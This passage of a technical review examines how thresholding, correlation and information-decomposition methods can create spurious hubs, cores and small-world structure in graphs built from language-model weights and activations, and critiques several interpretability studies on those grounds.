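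The closest published analysis is by Cantwell, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks*. In their model, nodes differ in the average level of their edges instead of the spread. The value for a pair of nodes is

$$X_{ij} = \sqrt{1-2\rho}\;Y_{ij} + \sqrt{\rho}\,(Z_i+Z_j)$$

where $Y_{ij}$, $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ are independent standard Gaussian draws and $\rho$ is the correlation between two edges that share a node. Thresholding these values produced heavy-tailed degree distributions that one could easily mistake for power laws, along with short paths and many triangles.

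Even a weak correlation is enough to create hubs. With $\rho = 0.05$ and a density of 1%, a node with $Z_i = 2$ connects to 2.7% of the others, and a node with $Z_i = -2$ connects to 0.22%. Two nodes that both have $Z = 2$ are connected with probability 6.6%, so the graph also has a dense centre. But it has no communities, and Cantwell and colleagues found that clustering falls towards zero as the graph grows. Thresholding therefore creates hubs and a dense centre more easily than it creates communities.

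### The same model with and without the core

The rescaling of gated neurons described earlier can create the core in the table without changing the model's outputs. Suppose two layers of gated neurons have vectors that are all the same length, and the up-projection $u$ is the reading vector. For a few neurons in the earlier layer, we multiply the writing vector $v$ by 1.2 and divide $u$ by 1.2. For a few in the later layer, we do the reverse. At a 1% cut-off, the graph between the two layers then has a density of 1% for pairs with no rescaled neurons, 3.2% for pairs with one and 7.4% for pairs with two, and undoing the rescaling removes this core.

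Larger factors have larger effects. If we double one neuron's $u$ and halve its $v$, a cut-off that keeps 1% of ordinary weights keeps about 20% of the weights in $u$ and almost none of those in $v$, so the neuron's total degree rises tenfold.

Rescaling can't explain every difference, though. If a neuron's $u$ and $v$ are both 20% longer than average, rescaling can shift the excess from one to the other, but the product of their lengths stays 44% above average. GPT-2's neurons don't have this symmetry, so when their weights differ in scale, they compute different functions.

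The most direct way to remove the effect of scale is to divide each virtual weight by the lengths of its two vectors before thresholding. Every edge then has the same scale, and in the example all three densities are 1%. *Multiscale Network Reduction Methodologies* (2009) applies a related adjustment, bistochastic filtering, to migration between more than 3,000 US counties. It rescales the rows and columns of the weight matrix until each has the same total. Both adjustments also remove differences in size that matter to the model. A graph built this way can show where a neuron's connections are concentrated, but not whether they are strong overall.

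### Rules for each layer and each node

Using a separate cut-off for each layer, set to keep the same share of weights in each, prevents a layer with larger weights from becoming a layer of hubs. But it doesn't remove the example's core if the neurons with larger weights are scattered across layers. The resulting graph also can't show that one layer is more strongly connected than another, because the cut-offs give every layer the same density.

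One can go further and let each node keep its own $k$ strongest edges. This fixes how many edges a node selects but not how many other nodes select it. In high-dimensional data, some nodes become far more popular than others, as Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, showed. They generated 10,000 random points, listed the five nearest neighbours of each, and counted how many lists each point appeared on. The average has to be five. The skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, increased sharply with the number of dimensions:

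| Dimensions | Uniform data | Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 |

The popular points were the ones closest to the centre of the data. To see why, write out the squared distance between a point $y$ and a possible neighbour $x$, with the centre at zero:

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert y\rVert^2 - 2\,x\cdot y$$

When we rank the neighbours of $y$ by distance, $\lVert y\rVert^2$ is the same for every $x$. The term $\lVert x\rVert^2$ does not depend on $y$, so a point with a small $\lVert x\rVert$ has an advantage on every list. In Gaussian data with $d$ dimensions, $\lVert x\rVert^2$ has a variance of $2d$ and $2x\cdot y$ has a variance of about $4d$, so a third of the variation is common to all lists. With 10,000 points in three dimensions, this hardly matters because most points have very close neighbours. In 100 dimensions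 no neighbours are that close, so a small advantage on every list can put a point on many of them.

If the rule ranks neurons by the size of their dot products, long vectors have a similar advantage because their products tend to be larger. Cosine similarity ignores length, and Radovanović and colleagues found no such hubs when they used it on Gaussian data, but they did find them in real data. For example, a set of film reviews with 11,885 dimensions had a skewness of 8.8, using lists of ten neighbours. Across 50 real data sets, skewness correlated more strongly with an estimate of how many dimensions the data effectively vary in (rank correlation 0.80) than with the total number of dimensions (0.62). Vectors in a 768-entry residual stream could therefore produce much weaker hubs than random vectors with 768 entries.

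Radovanović and colleagues also state that the effect doesn't occur if the rule joins all pairs of points closer than a fixed distance. That seems too general. In 100-dimensional Gaussian data, a typical point is 10 units from the centre. If the distance limit is set so that such a point has 1% of the others as neighbours, a point 8.5 units from the centre has about 13%.

The disparity filter is a more careful local rule, which Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani (2009), in *Extracting the multiscale backbone of complex weighted networks*, designed for networks whose weights span many orders of magnitude. For a node $i$ with $k$ edges, it divides each weight by the node's strength to get that edge's share, $p_{ij} = w_{ij}/s_i$. The null model breaks a stick of length 1 at $k-1$ random points and uses the $k$ pieces as the shares. The probability that a given piece is at least as long as $p_{ij}$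 is

$$\alpha_{ij} = 1-(k-1)\int_0^{p_{ij}}(1-x)^{k-2}\,dx = (1-p_{ij})^{k-1}$$

The filter keeps an edge if $\alpha_{ij}$ is below a chosen level $\alpha$ at one or both of its ends. This level sets how surprising an edge must be to be kept, so the number of edges kept is not fixed in advance.

Serrano and colleagues tested the disparity filter on a network of 1,078 US airports with 11,890 links weighted by passenger numbers. At $\alpha = 0.05$ it kept 17% of the links but 66% of the airports and 83% of the traffic, while an absolute cut-off that kept the same amount of traffic lost many more small airports. Thresholds can also hide real hubs as well as create false ones. *backbone* (2022), which presents a software package for such filters, gives a small example in which a cut-off at the average weight obscures a hub-and-spoke structure that the disparity filter preserves.

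The filter can still change the degree distribution. The airport network's degree distribution was heavy-tailed but fit a power law only after filtering. In the earlier five-node graph, the filter removes every edge at the usual level of $\alpha = 0.05$. It keeps the two edges of weight 0.9 once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.146, and node 3 becomes a hub only when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.32.

Dense Gaussian layers are also a poor fit for the filter, which works best when a few edges carry most of a node's strength. Serrano and colleagues measure this concentration with $k\sum_j p_{ij}^2$, which is 1 when all edges are equal and close to 2 under the null model if $k$ is large. For Gaussian weights of any scale it is $\pi/2$, or 1.57, so the weights are more even than under the null model. As a result, an $\alpha$ of about 0.04 keeps 1% of an ordinary neuron's weights. A core neuron's edge is not unusually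 large compared with that neuron's other weights, but it is large compared with the weights at an ordinary neuron. The filter keeps an edge that passes at either end, so the core neuron keeps 3.2% of its edges, the same share as with a single cut-off.

The table compares the rules when each keeps 1% of the edges within the periphery. It assumes that core neurons are few and scattered across layers, and that every node has many edges.

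| Rule | Periphery–periphery | Core–periphery | Core–core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cut-off, fixed density or one cut-off per layer | 1% | 3.2% | 7.4% |
| Strongest 1% at each node, or disparity filter; either end is enough | 1% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Strongest 1% at each node, or disparity filter; both ends must qualify | 1% | 1% | 3.2% |
| Division by both vector lengths, then one cut-off | 1% | 1% | 1% |

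Requiring both ends to qualify removes the extra links to the periphery, but the core is still three times as dense as everything else.

### Trees, percolation and keeping every edge

A maximum spanning tree keeps the strongest set of edges that joins all $N$ nodes without forming a loop. It always has $N-1$ edges, so there is no threshold to choose. Serrano and colleagues object that a tree destroys all clustering because it has no loops.

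A tree also always contains a bottleneck, which is a worse defect for anyone looking for a core. Every tree has a node whose removal leaves no piece with more than half of the nodes. In a tree of 144 heads, removing that node splits the other 143 into pieces of at most 72. At least 72 × 71 = 5,112 of the 10,153 pairs of remaining heads are then in different pieces, and in the original tree the only path between the two heads of such a pair runs through the removed node. So one head lies on more than half of the shortest paths between the others, even if the weights are noise.

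Percolation rules raise the cut-off until the graph is about to break into disconnected pieces. *A Percolation-based Thresholding Method with Applications in Functional Connectivity Analysis* (2017) proposes such a rule because a poorly chosen threshold can distort centrality, but warns that its repeated calculations may not suit very large networks. The rule also tends to choose a strict cut-off when the graph is large. A random graph needs an average degree of roughly $\ln N$ to stay connected. For 36,864 neurons, that is about 10.5, or a density of around 0.03%. At that density, a neuron of scale 1.2 has more than eight times the degree of an ordinary one.

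The alternative is to keep every edge and use its weight. *Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods that do this and presents them as a response to several problems with thresholding. In the example, keeping the weights preserves the true sizes of the differences: a core neuron has 20% more strength than an ordinary one, and core–core edges are 44% heavier on average.

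However, measures based on paths can reintroduce a threshold. They require a length for each edge, commonly $1/|w|$. Two edges of weight 2 then form a route of length 1, which is shorter than a direct edge of weight 0.5, whose length is 2. A dense graph nearly always has a detour like this, so the shortest paths use mainly the strongest edges, and most of the others do not count toward betweenness.

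### Does the thresholded network still work?

One can test a graph that leaves out 99% of a model's weights by setting those weights to zero in the model and checking whether it still performs its task. This is magnitude pruning, a standard way to compress neural networks. If the pruned model fails, the hubs in the graph belong to a network that doesn't compute what the original did.

A network with Gaussian weights would probably fail if only its largest weights were kept. If a neuron's inputs are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between its total input before and after pruning is the square root of the share of squared weight that survives. The largest 10% of Gaussian weights hold 44% of the squared weight, so keeping only those gives a correlation of 0.66. Keeping the largest 1% gives 0.29, and keeping the largest 0.1% gives 0.11. Trained networks may do better, because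 their weights can have heavier tails and their inputs are not independent.

Jankowski and colleagues ran this check and some harsher ones on their small image classifiers. Each network had one hidden layer of 64 ReLU neurons and learned to tell two classes of image apart. For handwritten digits, they used visual similarity to choose an easy pair, 0 and 7, and a hard pair, 7 and 9. They trained 100 networks from different starting weights and did not retrain them after pruning. As they deleted the smallest weights, accuracy fell much faster on the hard pair than on the easy one.

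Pruned networks keep the sizes of their remaining weights, but degree and betweenness are usually computed on an unweighted graph. The team's second check, binarisation, is closer to that case because it replaces every remaining weight with +1 or −1. With all edges present, the binarised networks stayed fairly accurate on the easy pair but were close to chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard pair rose abruptly as the team removed more of the weakest edges. At some densities, the binarised network did better than the pruned network with its original weights. Removing edges at random or starting with the strongest did not have this effect.

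In a binarised network, a weight close to zero counts as much as a large one, so removing the weak edges probably removes noise. In line with this explanation, flipping the signs of some of the weakest weights improved the binarised networks, and so did adding a moderate amount of noise before binarising. Jankowski and colleagues caution that this doesn't make the weakest weights the most important ones. A sparse unweighted graph can therefore describe a trained network better than a dense one, at a density that depends on the task.

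The comparison across tasks supports that. The team binarised networks for every pair of digits and, separately, shuffled the weight sizes among edges of the same sign. The accuracy losses from the two treatments had a rank correlation of 0.96 across pairs. Some pairs lost very little accuracy, but binarisation reduced accuracy for 1 and 7 to about 50%, which is chance.

Preserving node strength, like preserving the positive and negative degrees, was not enough to maintain accuracy. Two other shuffles kept the total positive and total negative weight of every node on one side of the layer but let the signs move between that node's edges, and accuracy again fell to chance.

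The team pruned DistilBERT one layer at a time. Performance fell quickly when they removed edges from the earliest layers, and with binarised weights it was soon close to chance. The deepest layers still performed well after extreme pruning, even with binarised weights. When the team pruned only the layer that encodes position, the activations in later layers stayed close to the originals until they had removed about 40% of its weights. The remaining density of about 60% is well above the densities common in brain imaging. A threshold on the whole graph would also prune every layer at once.

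A graph can pass the test and still have kept the wrong edges, because a small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on a small input. Attribution graphs try to address this problem by estimating influence.

### Transformers trained with sparse weights

Training can also make the weights sparse, so no later cut is necessary. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, to about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

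The missing edges in these sparse models are weights that are exactly zero when the model runs, so degree describes the model itself. Degree is also more stable than in a dense model, because rescaling a neuron changes its nonzero weights but not its zeros. Rotating the residual stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero, so the sparse model has preferred axes. This makes individual stream entries much more reasonable nodes than in a dense model.

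The team wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform each one with every other node fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar overall performance. The circuit for closing a string with the matching quotation mark consisted mainly of two MLP neurons and two attention channels (single entries of a head's internal vectors). These four nodes had 41 edges, and the circuit used nine of them. In another model, a circuit for counting nested brackets used six channels with 283 edges. The nodes averaged about 10 edges each in the first circuit and 47 in the second. No dense model could show such a difference without a threshold.

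There is some evidence that individual edges are meaningful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, which is not the case in dense models.

The training rule still shapes the graph. It keeps the largest weights, so a neuron with a larger scale may keep more of them, as it would under an ordinary cut-off. But here the remaining weights continue to train, and the finished model works with the edges it has. The rule also gives every matrix the same share of nonzero weights and is meant to leave each neuron and attention channel at least four, which limits how much density can vary between layers and how low a degree can go. A hub in such a model is a real feature of its wiring, but it might result more from the rule than from the task. Training more models with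 a different rule for choosing the weights could test this.

Gao and colleagues measured circuit size and did not look for hubs or a core. Finding a core in a sparse model would not show that dense models have one. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the team has only preliminary results from linking sparse models to dense ones.

### Reporting a range of densities

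For a dense model, no single density is clearly right, so a study should report results over a range of densities chosen in advance. Spacing the densities by ratio, for example 30%, 10%, 3%, 1%, 0.3% and 0.1%, is more informative than using equal steps, because the effects of scale grow fastest in the sparse graphs. At each density, the study should report the cut-off, the number of nodes that still have an edge, the hubs by name, and the performance of the pruned model.

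It is tempting to treat hubs that persist across densities as real. In the scale example, however, the same neurons are hubs at every density. A better test is to predict each node's degree from its scale. If node $i$ has $n$ possible edges whose root-mean-square weight is $s_i$, the expected degree under Gaussian weights is

$$\hat{k}_i(t) = 2n\left[1-\Phi(t/s_i)\right]$$

An analyst can then plot the observed degrees against this prediction at each cut-off. If a neuron's degree is 1.3 times the ordinary value at 30% density, 1.7 times at 10%, 3.2 times at 1% and 6.1 times at 0.1%, its weights are simply 20% larger. A neuron whose degree rises well above its predicted curve has a few unusually strong connections, which are worth examining. The formula needs adjusting if the other ends of the edges also differ in scale, or if the weights of ordinary neurons are far from Gaussian.

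Small-world measures also need a comparison at every density. Muldoon, Bridgeford and Bassett (2015), in *Small-World Propensity in Weighted, Real-World Networks*, built artificial networks with nested modules and long paths. These should not count as small-world, but the usual index classified them as small-world at low and medium densities. Their alternative measure barely changed with density in the same networks, and its weighted version requires no threshold.

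## Activation-correlation graphs

Researchers build an activation-correlation graph from the activity of a model's units, whereas a weight graph counts a large weight as a strong connection even if the signal it multiplies barely varies. They run the model on some text, record each unit's activity, compute a similarity for every pair of units, keep the strongest similarities as edges and measure the resulting graph. Neuroscientists build graphs from brain scans in the same way.

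The usual similarity measure is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when two units rise above and fall below their own averages together. It doesn't depend on either unit's average or scale, so rescaling a gated neuron by a positive number changes its strength in a weight graph but not its correlations. However, the correlations in a graph constrain each other, and that alone can make the graph look organised.

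### Correlation closes triangles

Once we subtract its average, each unit's series of activities is a vector, and the correlation between two units is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The angle between units $x$ and $z$ can't exceed the angle from $x$ to $y$ plus the angle from $y$ to $z$. In terms of correlations,

$$r_{xz}\;\ge\; r_{xy}\,r_{yz}-\sqrt{(1-r_{xy}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}$$

A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26°. If $x$ and $z$ both correlate with $y$ at 0.9, they are at most 52° apart, so their own correlation is at least 0.62. The bound is much looser for weaker correlations. If both are 0.5, the correlation between $x$ and $z$ can be as low as −0.5.

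The third correlation is usually well above this minimum. If $x$ and $z$ are related only through $y$, their correlation is the product of the other two, which is 0.81 in the first case. With a cut-off of 0.8, the graph would then have an edge between $x$ and $z$, completing a triangle even though the two units have no direct connection.

Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš (2012), in *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems*, showed that a correlation graph can appear small-world even when the underlying wiring is random. They simulated 100 units connected at random with a density of 0.1, recorded 300 time steps, and kept enough correlations to match that density. Clustering was 0.108 in the random wiring and 0.236 in the correlation graph, while path length rose only from 2.16 to 2.31, which gave a small-world index of 2.04.

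More data does not remove the effect. In their model, each unit's next value is a weighted sum of the current values plus noise. If $A$ is the symmetric matrix of weights, the covariance matrix with unlimited data is

$$\Sigma = (I-A^2)^{-1} = I + A^2 + A^4 + \dots$$

They set $A$ proportional to $S+\alpha I$, where $S$ is the random wiring and $\alpha$ is the influence of a unit on its own next value. Then $A^2$ is proportional to $S^2+2\alpha S+\alpha^2 I$, and each entry of $S^2$ counts the neighbours that two units share. When the coupling is weak and $\alpha = 1$, a direct link adds 2 to the covariance and each shared neighbour adds 1. Two unlinked units with three shared neighbours therefore look more connected than two linked units with none.

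The index was well above 1 in most of the settings that Hlinka and colleagues tried, and it generally rose as the graph became sparser. It reached the hundreds in some cases, but only about 10 when they counted only connected graphs.

Even units with no connections show a version of this. According to *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information*, Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore found small-world properties in correlation graphs of independent processes. The cause is limited data. If all the series are independent noise but $x$ and $z$ both correlate with $y$ by chance, the correlation between $x$ and $z$ is on average the product of those two correlations instead of zero. A random graph with 10% of the possible edges would have a clustering of 0.10. Keeping the top 10% of correlations between independent series gives about 0.14 when each series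 has 300 samples, and about 0.25 when each has 20.

Successive tokens are rarely independent samples. If consecutive values have a correlation of 0.9 in both activation series, 300 tokens estimate the correlation between the series about as precisely as 31 independent samples would.

Researchers have reported small-world graphs for earthquakes, the climate and the brain. *Inferring complex networks from time series of dynamical systems* (Bialonski, 2012) shows that one can expect the method of analysis alone to produce signs of small-world structure, whatever the actual interactions.

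### Edges without communication

Two units can also correlate because something else drives both. If half of each unit's variance comes from one common signal, every pair correlates at 0.5. In a transformer, such signals include the topic, the punctuation, the type of question and the position in the text. If two units' activations both drift upwards over a text and the drift accounts for 30% of each one's variance, they correlate at 0.3 without any other relation. For comparison, chance correlations over 256 independent tokens have a standard deviation of about 0.06.

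Common signals also affect which nodes become hubs, because a node's degree then depends on the size of its group. Suppose 72 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small respond to the same signal, and their correlations with each other are the strongest in the model. Those 72 heads form 2,556 pairs. A graph with a density of 0.25 has 2,574 edges, so nearly all its edges are within that group. Each head in the group has a degree of at least 71, while at least half of the other heads have no edges. All 72 would count as hubs by degree, even if none of them connects one group to another.

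A single token can have the same effect as a shared signal. In many transformers, a few entries of the residual stream take extremely large values at certain tokens, often the first. A constant large value would not matter, since correlation ignores the average, but a spike does. Suppose two entries are independent at all other tokens and both are $M$ standard deviations above their usual average at one. Over $T$ tokens their correlation is then about

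$$r \approx \frac{M^2}{T+M^2}$$

With 256 tokens, a shared spike of 16 standard deviations gives a correlation of 0.5, and one of 50 gives 0.91. Even with 1,024 tokens, the larger spike gives 0.71. All entries that spike at the same token would therefore be strongly linked in every text that contains such a token. Leaving out the first token and other extreme positions, or correlating ranks instead of values, would show how many edges depend on those positions.

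### Hubs among the entries of the residual stream

Zheng and colleagues built a separate graph for each text, with the entries of the hidden state at one layer as nodes. Each edge is the Pearson correlation between two entries over the text's 256 to 1,024 tokens. They then trained simple predictors, called probes, to estimate the model's perplexity on a text from its graph. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the actual next tokens a higher probability.

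The study used about 10,000 texts per model and tested the probes on texts held out from training. For GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a linear probe on the graph explained 85–86% of the variance in perplexity, while a linear probe on the activations explained 40–42%. Removing up to 90% of the edges made little difference. With only 1% of edges left, a probe on the graph still explained more than 60% of the variance. The middle layers gave the best predictions.

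The correlations carry information about how well the model predicts a text, but the arrangement of the edges may not be what matters. The graph for GPT-2 contains 294,528 correlations, compared with 768 entries in an activation vector, so its probe has far more inputs. Text length might also help the probe. Chance correlations are about twice as large over 256 tokens as over 1,024, and models usually predict later tokens better because they have more context. A probe could therefore infer perplexity partly from the noise in the graph. Using texts of equal length would rule this out.

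The evidence for hubs comes from a second analysis, in which Zheng and colleagues averaged the graphs over all texts for two Qwen2.5 models and picked the 50 entries with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of them were hubs in every text. They call this a default network, after the stable patterns of connection in the brain. But if the correlations came from spikes at the first token, the same entries would also be hubs in every text.

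They also tested the hubs by intervention. In five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, they set 1% of the entries in the middle layer to zero at every token and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Zeroing random entries lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Zeroing the entries with the highest activation lowered it by at least 20%, and zeroing the hubs lowered it by 45.4% in the smallest model and 69.8% in the largest.

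This is strong evidence that the hub entries matter. It also helps answer the objection that the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. If training treated all directions alike, removing one set of entries should do about as much damage as removing another.

The model's failure when the hubs are set to zero is weaker evidence that the rest of the network communicates through them. Each layer first divides the stream by its overall size. If a few entries hold 90% of the squared size, setting them to zero makes every other entry about three times as large after the division. The model would fail even if no other entry depended on the information in the hubs. Replacing each hub with its average value would be a fairer test, because it removes the information and keeps most of the size.

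The hubs still depend on the axes. Suppose two entries have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. Rotating the stream by 45° replaces them with their sum and difference, which are uncorrelated. Similarly, some rotation of the whole stream removes every correlation over a given collection of texts, which would leave the averaged graph with no edges. Such a rotation need not change what the model computes.

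The same degree ranking worked for pruning. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, switching off the 10% of entries with the lowest degree in one middle layer reduced MMLU accuracy by only 2.86%. Zheng and colleagues say they have not yet identified small-world structure or modularity in these graphs. Since all the nodes belong to one layer, none can pass a signal to another within the graph. A connective core could therefore appear only in a graph that spans several layers.

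### Small-world structure among attention heads

Huang and colleagues built such a graph, with the attention heads of all layers as nodes. They had each model answer 400 questions from DRE-Bench, a test of abstract reasoning, half about attributes of objects and half about spatial relations. For each head and question, they averaged the query vector over all tokens of the answer. An edge therefore measures whether two heads' queries are related, not what the heads write to the residual stream.

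Because a query is a vector, an ordinary correlation won't do. The team reduced each head's queries to the directions that account for 99% of their variance, then used canonical correlation analysis. This method finds the weighted combination of one head's directions that correlates best with some combination of the other's, then the next best pair, and so on. It gives a list of canonical correlations $\rho_1, \rho_2, \dots$, and the similarity of heads $i$ and $j$ is

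$$S_{ij} = \sum_q \operatorname{atanh}(\rho_q)$$

The graph keeps the top 25% of pairs. Huang and colleagues chose this density after trying several, because it allowed consistent comparisons across model families. They then compared the small-world index with how well each model predicted the correct answers. The list here gives the six models from best to worst, with the head counts from their published configurations.

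| Model | Attention heads | Index, attribute questions | Index, spatial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1,600 | 1.82 | 1.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | 1.38 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,152 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The models rank in the same order by performance and by the index. But larger models have more heads and also perform better, and for the attribute questions the rank correlation between head count and the index is 0.90. Six models from two families are not enough to separate performance from size.

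Comparing training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B avoids this problem, because the number of heads stays fixed. The index also rose during training, from 0.68 and 0.46 after 4,000 steps to 1.01 and 1.19 at the end. Both values were below 1 at all six earlier checkpoints, so by this measure the graph was less small-world than random graphs with the same degrees. The reported spread over three runs is also large, such as 0.9996 ± 0.88 near the end of training. If those figures are in the same units as the index, many of the differences between checkpoints are smaller than this spread.

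#### What the index measures at this density

At a density of 0.25, the efficiency half of the index can hardly raise it above 1, so an index above 1 comes almost entirely from clustering. In a random graph of 672 heads, two heads without an edge share about 42 neighbours on average, so practically every pair is within two steps. The efficiency is then 0.25 + 0.75 × ½ = 0.625, the highest possible value at this density, which a real graph can match but hardly exceed.

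Clustering can even make up for having no communication at all. Divide the heads into four equal groups, link every pair within a group, and leave out all links between groups. The density is about 0.25, the clustering is 1 and the efficiency is 0.25. A degree-preserving random graph has a clustering of about 0.25 and an efficiency of 0.625, so the index is

$$\frac{1}{0.25}\times\frac{0.25}{0.625} = 1.6$$

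This is about the same as the value for Qwen3-8B. An index of 1.6 is therefore not enough to tell whether the heads form a network with short routes between groups.

#### Similarity between unrelated heads

Canonical correlations are high even for unrelated data when there are many directions and few questions. With $p$ directions per head and $n$ questions, the largest canonical correlation between two independent heads is about

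$$\rho_{\max} \approx 2\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{n}\left(1-\tfrac{p}{n}\right)}$$

If each head keeps 100 directions, the value is 0.87 with all 400 questions. The index values are published separately for the two kinds of question, and if each graph used only its own 200 questions, the value would be close to 1.

Adding up the correlations makes this worse, since heads with more directions have more correlations to add. With 400 questions, two independent heads that each keep 100 directions have an expected similarity of about 52. The expected similarity falls to about 27 if one of them keeps 50 directions, and to about 16 if both do. Suppose half of the heads keep 100 directions and half keep 50. Pairs in which both heads keep 100 make up almost exactly 25% of all pairs, so a density of 0.25 links those heads into a dense core and leaves the rest with almost no edges, even though the data are independent.

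Heads in the same layer also share a real input. Each query is a linear function of the normalised stream, apart from additional processing steps in some models, so two heads in a layer apply different matrices to the same averaged stream. If that stream varies mainly in a few dozen directions across the questions, both heads' queries will reflect most of them, and their canonical correlations will be close to 1 even if their weights are random. The atanh function gives such values extra weight, so that one correlation of 0.999 counts about as much as seven of 0.5. Heads in the same layer might therefore form clusters before any training. Running the same analysis on a randomly initialised model would show whether they do.

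#### Important heads and bridges

As mentioned earlier, important heads tend to have low bridge scores, which seems to count against a connective core. Huang and colleagues measured importance by how sensitive the model's error was to small changes in the size of a head's output. They divided the graph into communities and defined

$$\mathrm{Bridge}_i = 1-\sum_k\left(\frac{s_{i,k}}{s_i+\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

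where $s_{i,k}$ is the total weight of head $i$'s edges to community $k$, $s_i$ is its strength, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A head with all its edges in one community scores about 0, while a connector hub, the kind of node that Shanahan's core needs, scores high.

However, a head with no edges has $s_{i,k}=0$ for every community, so its bridge score is exactly 1. In the example with independent data, the heads in the dense half would score about 0 and most of the others would score 1 or close to it. Important heads might therefore have low bridge scores only because they vary in more directions. Repeating the comparison without isolated heads, and among heads with similar numbers of directions, would show whether this is the case. Even if the result held up, a high bridge score would mean only that a head behaves somewhat like several groups, and a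 head could relay information between groups without resembling any of them.

A companion "core score", the share of a head's edge weight within its own community, has a different problem. In Llama-3.2-3B, 49.4% of the most important quarter of heads scored above the median, compared with 23.8% of the rest. That makes 203 of 672 heads above the median instead of the expected 336, so at least 133 heads must have exactly the median score, which is hard to explain.

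The team tested both scores by pruning. Their method removes fewer weights from heads with high core and low bridge scores, and from layers where such heads are common. It gave lower perplexity than the competing methods for all six models. In Qwen3-8B with 70% of the weights removed, perplexity was 20.1, compared with 25.1 for the best alternative and 30.1 for the same pruning algorithm without special allocation.

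With the layer scores alone, perplexity was 30.3, no better than without them. With the head scores alone, it was much worse, at 40.1. With a second pruning algorithm, the layer scores alone reduced perplexity from 71.1 to 58.3, but the head scores alone raised it to 97.6. The pruning results therefore give little support to the claim that these scores identify the important individual heads.

### The synergistic core

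A third study, which Shanahan co-wrote, comes closest to Shanahan's idea. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes redundant information, which either unit in a pair provides alone, from synergistic information, which requires both units. For example, if a light is on when exactly one of its two switches is up, you need to know the positions of both switches to tell whether it is on, so that information is synergistic.

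Earlier research found that synergy in the human brain is concentrated in regions associated with complex thought and a global workspace. To look for a counterpart in language models, the team gave several models 60 prompts, from grammar corrections to creative writing, and generated 100 tokens for each. At every token, they recorded the length of each head's output vector. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, they replaced heads with experts, the alternative MLPs among which the model routes each token.

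They then measured how much information the current activity of each pair of heads gives about the pair's next activity, and split this information into 16 terms. They used two of these terms: redundancy that stays redundant from one token to the next, and synergy that stays synergistic. They ranked the heads by average synergy and by average redundancy, then ordered them by the difference between the two ranks. In Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 Lite, the middle layers were the most synergistic and the first and last layers the most redundant.

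The pattern seems to depend on training. In Pythia-1B it was absent at the earliest checkpoints and developed gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. This is an important control, and the other two studies lack a comparison with a randomly initialised model. Because the ranks always put some heads at the top, they show where synergy is relatively high but not how much there is.

#### Does the measure detect integration?

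The split into redundancy and synergy requires a choice. For two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a target $Y$, there are three measurable quantities but four unknowns: redundancy, synergy and the unique contribution of each source. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, state that the study sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two sources' separate information:

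$$\mathrm{Red} = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\,I(X_2;Y)\}$$

The study's methods section describes a closely related rule that takes the minimum for each outcome separately. Rosas, who co-wrote the study, notes with Riedl in another paper that the simple minimum may be unsuitable for non-Gaussian data, where it is an upper bound on redundancy. Since the totals are fixed, overestimating redundancy also overestimates synergy by the same amount.

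Suppose two heads are independent, and each one's activity provides 0.2 bits about its own next value and none about the other's. Each head alone then provides 0.2 bits about the pair's next state, and the two together provide 0.4. The rule therefore sets redundancy at 0.2 bits and counts the remaining 0.2 as synergy.

The full 16-term version behaves similarly. Persistent redundancy is 0, because neither head predicts the other. Persistent synergy is 0.4 bits, with four other terms at −0.2 bits each to balance the total. More generally, if two independent heads provide $a$ and $b$ bits about their own futures, their persistent synergy is $2\min(a,b)$. A head can therefore rank as highly synergistic because its activity is steady over time and unrelated to that of other heads.

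This would also create a core in the graph. When every edge has weight $2\min(a,b)$, keeping the strongest 10% of edges links the steadiest 32% of heads to each other and leaves the other heads with no edges. The team drew its networks with the top 10% of connections. Across all the models it examined, the synergy network had higher global efficiency and the redundancy network was more modular, as in the brain. But redundancy measures overlap between heads, and overlap tends to form groups for the same reason that correlation closes triangles. The synergy network could be more efficient simply because steady heads are strongly linked to each other.

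The trained models' synergy may still be real. Training might produce genuine integration in the middle layers, or it might make the heads there steadier and less alike. One could distinguish these by measuring synergy between one head's activity on one prompt and another head's activity on a different prompt. Any synergy that remains cannot come from the two heads working together.

#### Ablations and fine-tuning

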